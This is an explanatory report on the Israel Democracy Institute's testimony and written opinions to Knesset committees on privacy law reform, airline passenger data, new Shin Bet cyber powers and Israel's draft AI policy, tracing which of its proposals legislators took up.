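# The Israel Democracy Institute's testimony to Knesset committees on privacy, AI and cyber bills

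## How the institute came to advise the Knesset on privacy law, 2016–2022

The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) is an independent, non-partisan research institute in Jerusalem that studies Israel's government, economy and society. Its researchers advise the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on legislation, and two of them do most of the work on technology bills. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who holds a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University, heads the program on democracy in the digital age, according to the institute's profile *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz, a senior researcher in the same program, wrote her doctorate on cybersecurity regulation, according to the profile *Dr. Rachel Aridor-Hershkovitz*. Their privacy work began outside parliament, with a law they drafted themselves.

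### How a bill moves through the Knesset

A bill becomes law after three readings, which are votes of the full Knesset. The Knesset's guide *The Legislative Process* (2016) sets out two routes. A government bill goes straight to its first reading and then to a committee, which prepares the text for the second and third readings, usually held on the same day. A private bill, proposed by one or more members of the Knesset (MKs), normally waits 45 days while a committee of ministers decides the government's position. It then goes through a preliminary vote, a committee and a first reading before it returns to committee.

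Committees do most of the rewriting of bills. Members can change clauses, merge bills or split them, provided they stay within the bill's subject. The committee's legal adviser then turns their decisions into a new version. Outside experts have no vote, but committees customarily hear parties with a stake in a bill. The Knesset usually publishes a transcript of each meeting, called a protocol.

Experts often submit their views in writing before they speak at a hearing. On November 30, 2023, the Israel Democracy Institute (2023) set out its position in *Privacy Protection Bill (Amendment 14)* for a hearing four days later. The consultancy Privacy Team (2024) sent the committee a letter on the same bill a day before a hearing, giving its views on wording that the Justice Ministry had proposed.

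Bills can wait a long time for such a hearing. In a study of government bills, the Israel Democracy Institute found that 80% had their longest idle period between the first reading and the start of committee debate. If an election is held during that wait, the new government can ask under the *Continuity of Debate on Bills Law* (1993) to carry on with a bill that passed its first reading in the outgoing Knesset. For an MK's private bill, a committee makes the request, and the MK must still hold a seat and agree.

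Continuity is meant to avoid repeating the early stages of legislation, as the Knesset's legal adviser explained in guidance on the subject (2025). The legal scholar Rivka Weill (2016), in *Continuity in Legislation under Scrutiny*, objected that it weakens the meaning of elections and lets one Knesset bind the next. The practice also makes an expert's influence harder to trace, because the legislators who hear a request may not be the ones who vote on it.

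### What counts as evidence of influence

A written opinion, the signed paper that an outside body sends to a committee or ministry, proves what IDI asked for and when, but not that anyone read it. A name on an attendance list is weaker evidence, because committee protocols carry a notice that these lists may contain errors, and a person can attend a meeting without speaking. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 347* of the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee (2024) opens with such a list, on which the chair, Simcha Rothman, is the only committee member, followed by several officials.

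Words in a protocol are better evidence, since they show what a researcher argued and how officials or legislators replied. To show influence, the record must also link those words to a change in the bill's text, as when a chair accepts a proposal aloud and the next version contains it. Without that link, the change could have come from the ministry, another expert or the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main foreign model in these debates.

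### A law from 1981

The statute that IDI wanted to replace began as a 1980 bill that did not mention databases. The bill dealt with intrusions by one person on another, such as reading someone's letters or eavesdropping. During the hearings, legislators worried that it ignored computers. *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* (Aridor-Hershkovitz, 2026) recounts that the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee (the Constitution Committee) appointed an expert panel under its chair, David Glass, and then added a second chapter on databases. The legislators were thinking of records such as the answers a political party collects door to door, or a doctor's notes on patients at a health fund.

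The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 had two main parts. One chapter contained a closed list of ways one person could infringe another's privacy. The other required database owners to register their databases with the state (the registration duty), restricted the use of information to the purpose of the database (purpose limitation), and let people inspect and correct the information held about them. Consent was the general justification. Section 1 reads: "No person shall infringe the privacy of another without his consent." Anyone who lacked consent had to rely on the defences elsewhere in the law, though security agencies had a broad exemption.

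The Knesset added rules on public bodies to the privacy law in 1985 and on data security in 1996. In 2007 it required consent to be informed and allowed damages without proof of harm. After that, Aridor-Hershkovitz writes, no substantial amendment passed until August 2024. In the meantime, MKs proposed bills on employers who monitor their staff, breach notification, minors and the right to be forgotten, and the government tabled its own bills in 2011 and 2018. New data-security regulations took effect in 2018. They covered how organisations should guard personal information, but not when they could lawfully use it. Much of IDI's later argument with the Justice Ministry concerned the lack of these substantive rules on use.

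The EU, meanwhile, adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. Consent had been only one of several lawful grounds for processing personal information in the EU since 1995. The GDPR made consent harder to rely on by requiring it to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and by letting people withdraw it at any time. It also gave people the right to move their data to another service or have it erased, and protected them against decisions based solely on automated processing. Organisations got new duties to assess risks, report breaches and design privacy into their systems, with heavy fines for violations.

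Israel had a commercial reason to follow. In 2011 the European Commission had recognised Israeli privacy law as adequate, a decision that lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Israeli companies and research institutes. By 2019 the Commission was reconsidering that decision.

### The institute writes its own law

In May 2016 IDI began a joint project with Haim Ravia, head of the cyber law group at the law firm Pearl Cohen Zedek Latzer Baratz. They brought together lawyers, academics and technologists from the public service, civil society and industry. The group did not agree on everything. Some members saw privacy as the ultimate human right of the digital world, while others worried about innovation and about small firms that could not carry the regulatory burden. According to IDI's profile of Shwartz Altshuler, she led the drafting team in 2018–2019.

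The result was a full draft law, which Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2019), in *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779*, presented as a replacement for the 1981 statute. Its central idea was to give consent less weight. The two researchers argued that, in practice, asking for consent had become a common way to make privacy violations look legitimate. Parents may agree to a camera in a preschool for the children's safety, they wrote, without foreseeing that software could later use the footage to rank the children by ability. Most people do not read terms of service. Consent can also expose people who never gave it, since someone who hands over genetic data reveals a good deal about their relatives.

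They proposed instead a list of legitimate grounds for using personal information, under which companies would have to justify what they do with it. Consent stayed on the list, but last "in order of appearance and importance". It had to be free as well as informed, though it could still be implied. People would have an absolute right to withdraw it, partly so that companies, knowing they could lose it suddenly, would look for a more secure ground first.

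There is a cost to this design. A company that no longer has to ask gains discretion, and the individual then depends on a regulator or a court to check its reasons. The draft tried to make up for that with stronger individual rights:

- to inspect personal information and learn its source, its purpose and who received it;
- to get an explanation when a decision that relies mainly on automated processing significantly affects a legal right or duty;
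- to transfer data to another platform;
- to have data deleted after withdrawing consent, or when someone used it unlawfully or for a different purpose.

The draft would require parental consent for children under 13, or under 16 for sensitive data. In return, companies could use information for a purpose similar to the original one. The draft would also abolish the registration duty, which the researchers called a dead letter. The Privacy Protection Authority, the Justice Ministry unit that enforces the law, would become an independent agency.

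It also removed the security services' exemption and proposed a separate law to give them explicit, proportionate powers. Part of the reasoning concerned EU law. In a comparative supplement to the draft law, Aridor-Hershkovitz (2019) explained that the GDPR does not regulate security agencies, but that the European Commission considers their access to personal data when it decides whether a country's law is adequate.

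### The letter of August 2020

The Justice Ministry preferred to amend the law in stages. On July 23, 2020, it published a draft for public comment, known as a legislative memorandum, that would update the law's definitions and narrow the registration duty. A separate draft on enforcement powers was on its way to ministers. The ministry promised a third text, on lawful grounds and individual rights, for later that year.

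IDI replied within two weeks, in a letter of August 4 to Attorney General Avichai Mandelblit and a senior ministry lawyer. Commenting on the *Privacy Protection Memorandum (Definitions and Reduction of the Registration Duty)*, the Israel Democracy Institute (2020) called the two existing drafts important and necessary but objected to the method. Most of their content dated from 2011 and 2012, and the researchers described the approach as patch upon patch. For example, the memorandum would repeal one clause on purpose limitation because the enforcement draft contained a broader version. If the memorandum passed first, the old clause would disappear before the new one took effect.

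The ministry wanted to keep mandatory registration for databases that covered at least 100,000 people and met one of four conditions, such as holding specially sensitive information (which includes medical data) or belonging to a public body. The researchers wanted to scrap the requirement. They argued that the threshold was a poor guide to risk because a smaller database of sensitive information can also cause serious harm.

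They also proposed that section 1 forbid infringements of privacy "except under the provisions of this law" instead of "without his consent". They now asked for less on security agencies than in 2019, however, saying the exemption could stay, subject to tests of necessity and proportionality.

### Gilad Kariv's private bill

The section 1 wording appeared again in *Privacy Protection Bill (Amendment – Strengthening the Right to Privacy and Its Protection)*, which MK Gilad Kariv tabled as private bill P/3179/24 on January 31, 2022 (Kariv, 2022). The bill proposed replacing the same words, and the replacement text is identical in Hebrew. In the explanatory notes, Kariv criticizes the government's pending privacy bill for lacking substantive rules and, at the end, acknowledges that IDI assisted in the drafting.

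Aridor-Hershkovitz goes further and says that IDI's 2019 draft was the main basis for Kariv's bill. She co-wrote that draft and so has a stake in the claim, which needs checking against the texts. Both documents borrow heavily from the GDPR, so they would be similar even if the bill had not drawn on the draft. The places where both depart from the GDPR in the same way are stronger evidence that it did.

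IDI's draft and Kariv's bill differ from the GDPR in at least two of the same ways. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. IDI's draft instead gives people an explanation of decisions based mainly on such processing, if they significantly affect a legal right or duty, and Kariv's section 13C does so in nearly the same terms. The GDPR also treats compliance with a legal obligation as a lawful ground for processing, while both Israeli texts make it a defence. According to Kariv's notes, this is to keep the burden of proof off the individual.

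Kariv followed IDI only partly on consent. He adopted the right to withdraw it, along with IDI's reasoning that this right would push companies towards other grounds. But he listed consent first among the grounds, whereas IDI had listed it last. The grounds are alternatives, so the order does not affect anyone's legal duties, though the researchers had attached meaning to it. For ordinary information, the other two grounds are a contract with the person and a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's privacy. For sensitive information, a company that relies on its legitimate interest must also have the person's explicit consent, which gives consent more weight than IDI's theory would.

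Kariv's bill also leaves out a good deal of IDI's draft. It amends the 1981 law rather than replacing it, keeps the registration duty and the security exemption, and has no special rule on parental consent. It has no separate right to data portability; the closest provision is a right to inspect one's information in a commonly used digital format. The bill also includes provisions that do not appear in IDI's English summary of its draft, such as a right to object to processing, class actions for privacy claims and a limitation period of seven years instead of two.

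The shared wording and the acknowledgement both support IDI's claim for the substantive rules. The claim is weaker for the parts of the 2019 draft on registration, security agencies and the regulator's independence, which Kariv did not take up.

Kariv had to reintroduce the bill after the November 2022 election because only bills that have passed a first reading can carry over to a new Knesset. His second version, P/8/25 of December 12, 2022, was identical, so the Knesset's legal department did not review it again. It never became law. The reform that passed, Amendment 13 of 2024, grew out of the government's bill.

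## What the institute asked for in the privacy bill hearings, 2022–2023

### The government's bill

The government published its bill, then called Amendment 14, on January 5, 2022. The bill merged the two drafts that IDI had criticised in 2020. The promised third text, with the substantive rules, was still missing. The government wrote in the bill's explanatory notes that the Justice Ministry intended to publish that text later.

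Much of the bill concerned enforcement. According to Dvash's *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021* (2021), the Privacy Protection Authority could then fine a company no more than NIS 25,000. In the version that the cabinet approved in November 2021, the basic fine ranged from NIS 5,000 for a small database of ordinary information to NIS 800,000 for specially sensitive information on more than a million people. Using information for the wrong purpose would quadruple the fine. The government had a reason to hurry because the EU was reviewing Israel's adequacy status, including the Authority's enforcement tools.

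The Constitution Committee had started its hearings by February 15, 2022, the date of law.co.il's *Israeli Knesset Commences Deliberations on an Amended Protection of Privacy Law* (2022). Ravia and Hammer (2022) described the opening session in an article with the same title. Haim Ravia had been IDI's partner in the 2019 draft law. Gilad Kariv, who chaired the committee, called the bill "only the beginning". Gilad Semama, the head of the Authority, said that administrative penalties were too weak to deter anyone and that criminal proceedings suited only extreme cases, which left him few tools for cases in between.

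Kariv was chairing hearings on the government's bill while his own bill, which contained the substantive rules, was pending. *Amendment 15 to the Privacy Protection Act* (2022), a client note by the law firm AYR, describes his bill in the rest of its title as bypassing the government.

By late June the committee had held two sessions on the key definitions, as Ravia and Hammer (2022) reported in *Deliberations Begin on the Amendment to the Israeli Privacy Protection Law*. After the November 2022 election, ministers approved carrying the bill over to the new Knesset, according to an April 3, 2023 Authority announcement covered in DataGuidance's *Israel* (2023). The committee resumed debate on December 4, 2023, under a new chair, Simcha Rothman.

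### Enforcement before rules

The Israel Democracy Institute sent its opinion, signed by Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler, four days before that session. Their main objection, which they had also made in the previous Knesset, was that the amendment had to come together with a reform of the substantive rules. They also argued that the gaps in the law mattered more since the war had begun in October, because attackers were trying to leak Israelis' private information and use it against them.

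The institute objected that the bill would bring far more information under the law and let the Authority impose heavy fines, but would not add any lawful grounds other than consent for using information. A company could therefore face a large penalty without knowing in advance what it was allowed to do.

Aridor-Hershkovitz's 2026 study, which cites the transcripts, gives the fullest account of how others answered. She attended most of the hearings and argued in them, so she is an advocate as well as a witness. According to her, the ministry's lawyers insisted on a partial amendment and promised that the substantive one, which they called Amendment 15, would follow. The ministry had explained in 2020 that lawful grounds and individual rights needed a delicate balance, and that it did not want to delay urgent bills that were ready. The Authority mainly wanted its new powers quickly, even under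 an incomplete law.

Rothman shared much of IDI's concern. In January 2024 he complained that nobody knew what information processing was permitted and what was forbidden. An earlier chair, David Rotem, had also told the ministry in June 2012 that he would rather deal with all the amendments together, and accused it of having a talent for dragging out laws for years. The ministry could point out that a larger bill would have taken even longer. But it had promised a second stage, and when Aridor-Hershkovitz published her study in March 2026, it had still not released a comprehensive draft.

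In its November letter, IDI refers readers to an earlier opinion for the full argument, which it dates June 3, 2023. The year may be a mistake for 2022, though this is unconfirmed. June 3, 2023, was a Saturday, months before the hearings resumed, while June 3, 2022, was nine days before the committee debated the definitions.

### When is a person identifiable?

The 1981 law defined information by a list of topics, such as a person's health, finances, opinions and beliefs. The bill instead defined it as any datum about a person who is identified or can be identified, directly or indirectly, by reasonable means. Its examples were a biometric identifier, an identity number "or any other unique identifying datum".

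IDI welcomed the change. Removing names from a dataset does not always protect the people in it, because someone may be able to identify them by combining it with other data. At a hearing on May 16, 2022, participants had worried that the definition's closing words about unique identifiers would cover data that did not belong in the definition. The researchers proposed keeping the definition as it was and clarifying the term "reasonable means" in either the explanatory notes or a statement by the Authority.

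To explain when data count as identifiable, the institute proposed the "motivated intruder" test, which comes from guidance by the British privacy regulator. Under the test, data are identifiable if someone with ordinary skills who wants to identify a particular person would succeed using the internet, libraries, public databases and ordinary research techniques.

The test gives companies something concrete to try, though it seems narrower than the GDPR. Aridor-Hershkovitz explains that European law also takes account of technology that only the company holding the data has. IDI suggested two places for the explanation, but neither would have put the test in the statute itself.

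On December 11, 2023, most attendees, from the public and private sectors, supported a broad definition. Rothman and several private-sector lawyers feared that it would trivialise privacy protection by applying the law to almost everything. Much like IDI, the lawyers proposed substantive rules, with duties that depend on the type, sensitivity and amount of information. The committee also discussed whether the law should cover anonymised data but did not settle the question.

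### Databases, holders and processing

The bill kept the term "database" and defined it as a collection of items of information held by digital means, excluding collections for personal, non-business use. IDI wanted to delete the term. The researchers pointed out that many of the law's duties applied to the database as a whole, so a single sensitive item could bring stricter duties for everything stored with it. According to Dvash's review, the basic fine for a database on 10,001 to 100,000 people was NIS 20,000 if the information was ordinary and NIS 200,000 if it was specially sensitive.

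The GDPR attaches duties to the information itself. IDI proposed that the bill do the same, which it acknowledged would require a lot of redrafting but thought worthwhile. The proposal failed, and the committee moved on to the narrower question of what should count as a database.

The existing law exempted some lists of names and contact details, and the bill would have ended the exemption. Rothman worried about a neighbourhood grocery that kept customers' names and email addresses. He argued that exempting short lists would give grocers a reason to collect less, and that most would ignore a law that covered every list. The Authority's representatives replied that even an email address can reveal private facts about its owner, and ministry officials added that criminals use such lists for phishing. The committee accepted Rothman's argument for an exemption.

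IDI also wanted the bill to drop the term "use" and keep only "processing", the international term, with a broad definition. The two terms overlapped. The law already defined "use" as including disclosure, transfer and delivery, and the bill added storage to that list and introduced "processing", which it defined as "collection or use". The researchers wrote that "use" sounds like what a customer does with a product.

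IDI also saw a possible loophole. The bill defined a "holder" as someone who provides a service to the organisation that controls a database and has permission to use the information for that service. A contractor that only collected information might therefore avoid a holder's duties. The government partly dealt with this in its explanatory notes, under which a contractor became a holder once it received and used the information, and storage counted as use. IDI doubted that anyone could collect information without storing it. The loophole was therefore probably small, but that also made it hard to see why the law needed two terms.

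In January 2024, the committee agreed that the distinction was unnecessary. Amit Yosov Amir, a ministry lawyer, did not defend it on principle, but he wanted to keep the word "use" because the data-security regulations relied on it and removing it could create inconsistencies. The committee kept both words and gave them the same meaning.

On December 26, 2023, Aridor-Hershkovitz and Rothman questioned the definition of a holder, which required a contract with the organisation in control. They thought this requirement could lead to hair-splitting, for example over whether someone who had received a username and password but had not yet touched the data was already a holder. Eidelman, the Authority's legal adviser, explained that the requirement was meant to show that an organisation's own employees were not holders.

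### Specially sensitive information

Without substantive rules, the label "specially sensitive" determined only which databases needed registration, how high a fine could be and how much security the information required. IDI expected a later reform to use the label to decide what companies could do with information, so it wanted the committee to choose the categories "with tweezers".

The bill listed eleven categories, including genetic information, political opinions and criminal history, and let the justice minister add more with the committee's approval. IDI objected to how the bill treated three subjects. The Justice Ministry had offered alternatives for all three on June 12, 2022, but none appeared in the text before the committee in late 2023.

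| Subject | Government bill | Ministry's alternative, June 2022 | IDI's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | No separate category | A personality assessment by a professional | "Data on a person's personality", as in the existing law |
| Health | Medical information as defined in the Patient's Rights Law | Information that relates directly to a person's physical or mental condition | Information on a person's health or mental condition |
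| Location | All location data and communications traffic data about a person | The same, except for a single location point that does not directly reveal certain other sensitive facts | Location and traffic data only if they can reveal other sensitive facts |

The ministry wanted to limit the personality category to judgements by professionals such as psychologists, so that it would not grow too wide. IDI says it objected at the June 2022 hearing and was glad the proposal had been dropped. Other people also judge character, and AI can now infer it. The researchers gave the examples of an employer whose AI monitoring system concludes that a worker handles pressure badly or is quick to anger, and a maths teacher who writes in a pupil's file that he is a liar and manipulative.

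The AI example is strong because software can produce such judgements about thousands of workers without a psychologist. The teacher's note shows why the ministry hesitated. Schools and employers routinely write down remarks about character, and IDI's wording would put those remarks in the same class as medical records. It would also worsen the database problem, since one remark could bring stricter duties for a whole set of files. IDI's position is more coherent if the committee accepts both requests, adding personality and deleting "database".

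**Health.** The Patient's Rights Law covers information that comes from treatment, whether medical, nursing, psychological or preventive. IDI listed health facts that this leaves out:

- a close relative's breast cancer;
- a history of smoking or of work in an asbestos factory;
- a home near a known source of pollution;
- readings from a smartwatch;
- a person's online searches.

The ministry's alternative no longer depended on treatment but required a direct link to the person's condition. Talia Agmon, representing the Health Ministry, had read that wording narrowly at the hearing. IDI replied that the Authority would still have to clarify what the new definition covered.

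IDI wanted a narrower category of specially sensitive location data than the government did. Its researchers accepted that location data are always personal information, but thought them specially sensitive only when they reveal something else, such as a visit to a clinic or an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. They cited a *New York Times* investigation that had traced people through supposedly anonymous phone data. They thought the ministry's exception for a single location point was too narrow, and they wanted the same test for traffic data.

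The test's weakness is that a company may not know what its location data reveal until someone analyses them. The researchers conceded this but thought the reference to the other sensitive categories gave enough protection.

### The comparison of December 6

Two days after the hearing of December 4, the Israel Democracy Institute wrote to the committee again. The researchers argued that the difficulty over definitions came mainly from uncertainty about the substantive law, since legislators were deciding what counted as sensitive before they knew what legal consequences the label would have. The letter left the requests of November 30 unchanged and added an annex comparing the bill's definitions with those of the EU, California, Canada and Australia.

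The annex supports IDI's position on databases. The EU, California and Australia do not use the term "database", and the Canadian equivalent concerns information held by government institutions. The annex also supports IDI's position on health data, since the GDPR covers "data concerning health" whether or not they come from treatment.

Foreign law gives mixed support for treating location as sensitive. The GDPR's list of special categories does not mention it, but California treats precise location as sensitive without IDI's extra condition. Support is weakest for personality, which is on none of the foreign lists of sensitive information in the annex. California mentions inferences about a person's psychological trends and aptitudes, but as ordinary personal information. IDI could still argue that Israel should go further, especially since existing Israeli law already treated personality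 as sensitive, but it could not rely on foreign practice for that argument.

### The dispute over registration

The existing law required registration of any database that covered more than 10,000 people, contained sensitive information or met one of several other conditions. The bill raised the thresholds:

- A database on more than 100,000 people would need registration if it belonged to a public body, if its main purpose was to supply information to others as a business, or if the information did not come from the people concerned or with their consent.
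- A database with specially sensitive information would need registration above 500,000 people. Between 100,000 and 500,000, the organisation would only have to notify the Authority.

In its explanatory notes, the government admitted that the Authority could not effectively supervise so many databases and that the EU had dropped a similar duty. Both points supported abolition, but the government kept a reduced version because the Authority's professional staff considered registration important for the riskiest databases. Dvash, who had coordinated a 2007 government review of the subject, also objected that a list of the country's largest and most sensitive databases would attract attackers.

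IDI asked the committee to abolish registration and instead require organisations to assess the effects on privacy and consult before they process information. It also asked for clear rules on lawful processing, similar to the GDPR's. The researchers wrote that the Authority itself had said it did not enforce registration and only checked it when investigating something else. They argued that narrowing the registration duty, rather than abolishing it, would only revive it.

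Their more serious complaint was that, as long as the law did not say which processing was lawful, the head of the Authority had the power to decide by approving or refusing a registration. They gave the example of a start-up building a platform that analyses its users' shopping habits. It would find out whether the Authority accepted its technology only after it had finished development and gathered data on more than 500,000 people. They argued that investors would be unlikely to put money into a company facing that uncertainty.

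The example has limits. Shopping habits counted as specially sensitive only if they revealed something else on the list, such as a health condition, so many platforms that collected data with their users' consent would not need to register. The bill also let a company keep using its data after it applied, and continue if the Authority did not decide within 90 days, although a refusal would still come when the company had the most to lose.

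The government said that people often mistake registration for a certificate that the processing is lawful. If anything, this made the start-up's position worse, because a refusal could stop the business and even approval would not guarantee that it was acting legally.

At the hearing of December 26, 2023, Aridor-Hershkovitz argued that the registration duty was too narrow. She said a company could avoid scrutiny by keeping its databases below the threshold, or process information without scrutiny until it reached that size. Others argued that the duty was still too broad. For example, an insurer that receives an accident report also learns about other drivers and witnesses who never agreed to it. Critics also noted that countries with registration duties tend to have lower incomes and weaker democracies. That is a poor argument, because the correlation doesn't show what registration does.

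Eidelman replied that the Authority seldom refused a registration and used that power mainly to guide organisations, by registering a database on condition that the applicant followed its instructions. At the January hearing, the Authority added that without registration it would struggle to find the databases that needed a closer look.

The first answer partly confirmed IDI's point, because it described an official setting conditions case by case where the statute set none. Aridor-Hershkovitz gives the example of a customer-service caller who stays on the line after hearing that the company records calls to improve its service. It is not clear under the law whether the caller has agreed to let AI analyse the conversation, so the head of the Authority would have to decide. Rothman shared the concern about this discretion but wanted to keep registration for public bodies, because the state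 can force people to hand over information.

### The Authority's status, prohibitions and lawsuits

The bill gave powers to a "commissioner" for data protection and barely mentioned the Privacy Protection Authority. IDI asked that the law define the Authority and state its independence and functions. The government had already recognised that independence in a decision of October 2, 2022, but could change this with another decision. The researchers argued that a body seeking powers to investigate and punish should have its status set out in law. Legislators on the committee also doubted that the Authority, which supervises government ministries as well as companies, was strong enough to confront the state.

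IDI also objected to how the bill described forbidden conduct. One clause would bar anyone from managing or holding a database of unlawfully obtained information, yet the bill did not define "managing" or "holding". Another would prohibit using information from a database without permission from the organisation in control, but did not mention collecting it. The researchers feared that start-ups would have to pay lawyers to interpret such clauses.

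The institute preferred one general rule in section 1. It returned to the wording of its 2020 letter and Kariv's bill, which replaced "without his consent" with a reference to the provisions of the law. This time it added "or under another law that regulates information processing", to cover fields such as health and finance. The proposal depended on the missing substantive rules, because without a list of lawful grounds like the one in Kariv's bill, companies would have had little to rely on beyond the law's existing defences.

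Kariv's bill had also included the last two requests, for a longer limitation period and for class actions. The courts accepted privacy class actions only when the violation arose between a business and its customer, and IDI wanted to allow them for any breach of the privacy law. The researchers did not insist that these two requests wait for the wider reform. They argued that the Authority could not deal with every violation and that the Knesset should let people enforce their rights in court straight away.

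## Testimony on AI, cyber and surveillance bills, 2023–2026

In February 2023, while hearings on the privacy bill were paused, Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler wrote to the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee about a bill on airline passengers. Travellers could not refuse to hand over their data, so the argument was about what the state could do with it.

### Airline passenger data

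The bill would make airlines send Israeli authorities two kinds of data on passengers and crew. Advance passenger information (API) is mainly passport and flight details. A passenger name record (PNR) is the airline's booking file, which can include an itinerary, contact details and payment information.

In its opinion of February 19, the institute praised some of the bill's safeguards but objected to the range of purposes for which passenger records could be used. The EU lets its members use these records only against terrorism and serious crime. The Israeli bill added illegal immigration, public health and the protection of animals and plants. The government acknowledged the difference in its explanatory notes but, in the researchers' view, did not justify it.

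The bill listed fewer offences than an earlier draft, but the researchers thought the list was still too broad. They asked why anyone would need passenger records to deal with pirated copies, company officers who publish misleading information, or the dismantling of stolen cars. They wanted the committee to keep only offences with a clear connection to passenger data.

The bill allowed two kinds of analysis. A "query" would respond to a specific threat, which the researchers compared to a ticking bomb. An "evaluation" would search the records for patterns and characteristics. The researchers considered evaluation a form of research and argued that officials could do it with data that did not identify anyone. This was stricter than their main foreign model, the EU directive on passenger records, which lets authorities analyse the records to develop criteria for picking out travellers. They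 also wanted the bill to define "automated processing", because it did not say which operations the term covered.

Access to the data was a larger problem. The Tax Authority would run a national centre for passenger data. The Shin Bet (domestic security), the Mossad (foreign intelligence) and the police could each keep a copy of the database on site and combine it with their own records. The health and transport ministries, the Population and Immigration Authority, and the Tax Authority, for its ordinary work, could ask the centre to process data for them.

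The centre would have a privacy officer and reporting duties, but these would not cover the copies, which the researchers called a way around the centre. If they were right, the bill's safeguards would be weakest at the agencies with the most power over travellers.

The researchers also found the Tax Authority an odd choice to run the centre and preferred the Population and Immigration Authority, which had already collected some passenger data in a pilot. This objection is less convincing, because the customs service does the job in the United States, as the researchers noted, and Israel's customs service is part of the Tax Authority.

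Passenger records can reveal much about a person's ethnic origin, finances and way of life. The EU directive forbids processing that would expose a traveller's ethnicity, political opinions or religion, and requires the authorities to delete such details immediately if they receive them. The bill had no equivalent rule, and the researchers warned that this could lead to unlawful discrimination. They also asked for rights to have data erased and to object to decisions based solely on automated processing, because the bill offered only rights to inspect, correct and update data.

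Their requests on the privacy officer were more modest. The bill already said that the head of the centre could dismiss the officer only with the consent of the head of the Privacy Protection Authority, and the researchers welcomed this. They wanted three changes:

- The head of the Privacy Protection Authority alone should set the qualifications for the job.
- The officer should hold no other post, except for handling complaints from the public.
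- The law should require the centre to give the officer the means to work independently.

A committee could make these changes by amending a few clauses, without writing new substantive rules for the whole privacy law. The opinion alone cannot show whether the committee made them.

### New powers for the Shin Bet

On December 11, 2023, the government published a memorandum to update the Shin Bet Law of 2002, with an emphasis on computers and cyber. The institute also sent comments on this memorandum, before there was a bill, to the legal adviser of the Prime Minister's Office on January 15, 2024. The comments are therefore a submission to the government, although they were partly meant to influence how the Knesset would later debate the subject.

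The researchers agreed that the law needed updating. It was about twenty years old, and petitioners had challenged the service's use of technology in the High Court. But the researchers were concerned that the memorandum would add intrusive powers without an independent body to supervise them.

| Proposed power | Who would normally approve it | Time limits and urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain whole databases, including those of private companies | The prime minister, after an opinion from the attorney general | Two years, renewable; the head of the Shin Bet could approve urgent requests |
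| Obtain communications and internet-use data from telecom companies, but not the content of conversations | The head of the Shin Bet, under rules set by the prime minister | Five years, renewable; the head would report each order within 72 hours |
| Search computers and phones covertly, for example with spyware | The prime minister, or a court if the device belonged to a lawyer, doctor or member of certain other professions | In urgent cases the head could approve a search and report it within 48 hours |
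| Disrupt a computer covertly, or delete or change its data | The prime minister | In urgent cases the head could approve an action for 48 hours |
| Use further powers over information that the law does not list | A committee of ministers, with the approval of a Knesset committee | A limited period, renewable |

The memorandum required decision-makers to check that each intrusion was necessary and that its benefit outweighed the harm to privacy. The institute said these tests were only for show, partly because the memorandum did not give targeted collection priority over bulk collection, which gathers data on many people who are not suspected of anything. An official could therefore approve a request for a whole database without considering whether a narrower one would be enough.

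The purposes were also very broad. The Shin Bet could obtain a database to prevent threats to the state or to protect people, information and places chosen by the government. It could then use the database for any of its functions, including security clearances for jobs, which is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation. The researchers also feared that a government could use the vague task of protecting people and places to keep critics or political rivals away. The only power they found suitably narrow in purpose was covert action against computers, which was allowed only in cases of terrorism or espionage that endangered lives or could seriously harm national security.

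The memorandum did offer some protection for specially sensitive information. The Shin Bet could not obtain a database that contained only such information, and could obtain a mixed one only if the sensitive information could be separated from the rest. But the memorandum did not specify who would separate it, or whether they would do so before or after the Shin Bet received the data. If they did it afterwards, the Shin Bet would already have the information that the rule was meant to keep from it.

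A security service could object that detailed public rules can help its targets avoid it. The researchers conceded that some of the vague wording might help preserve secrecy or keep the law usable as technology changed. They wanted the public to know when and under what conditions the service could use its powers, but said they were not asking it to reveal its methods.

The institute had recent examples to support its demand for outside supervision. During the pandemic, the government had used the Shin Bet's tracking powers to trace people who had been near coronavirus patients, a task far from the narrow security purposes of those powers. The police had also caused controversy by using the phone-hacking system Saifan, the Hawk Eye camera network, which recorded citizens' movements, and an algorithm that picked out arriving passengers at Ben Gurion Airport. The institute concluded that supervisors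 needed technical expertise as well as legal authority.

On the day the researchers sent the letter, the European Commission confirmed that Israel's privacy law still met the EU standard, but said it would keep monitoring how Israeli security agencies obtained and used personal data. The Constitution Committee was then working on what became Amendment 13. The researchers wrote that Israel was contradicting itself, since one committee was strengthening privacy while the government planned wider surveillance.

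The Israel Democracy Institute asked the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee to hold its future debate on the Shin Bet law openly and with public participation, as the Constitution Committee was doing with the privacy bill. Without open hearings, an outside institute would have little chance to answer officials' arguments, and no public minutes would show whether anyone had considered what it said.

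### The argument over an AI law

AI policy was at an even earlier stage. On October 30, 2022, the innovation minister, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, published a draft policy on AI regulation and ethics for comment. It was the first time an Israeli government had asked the public about principles for the use of AI. The draft listed risks including privacy violations, cyberattacks and discrimination in automated decisions. It opposed a law covering AI in every sector but said this might change as the technology matured.

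The institute's reply to the AI policy came in December 2022 from Shwartz Altshuler and three co-authors. They left the draft's ethical principles largely aside and concentrated on its plan for regulation. Their views reached the Knesset through a research paper that Roy Goldschmidt of its Research and Information Center wrote for a hearing of the Science and Technology Committee. Goldschmidt (2023), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, summarised three objections:

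- Soft regulation and ethical guidelines alone were out of step with developments abroad and would open an unnecessary gap between Israel and other developed countries.
- The policy concentrated on private companies and ignored the use of AI in the public sector.
- It made little sense to regulate AI in isolation while neglecting related fields, such as privacy and cyber, where regulation had already failed.

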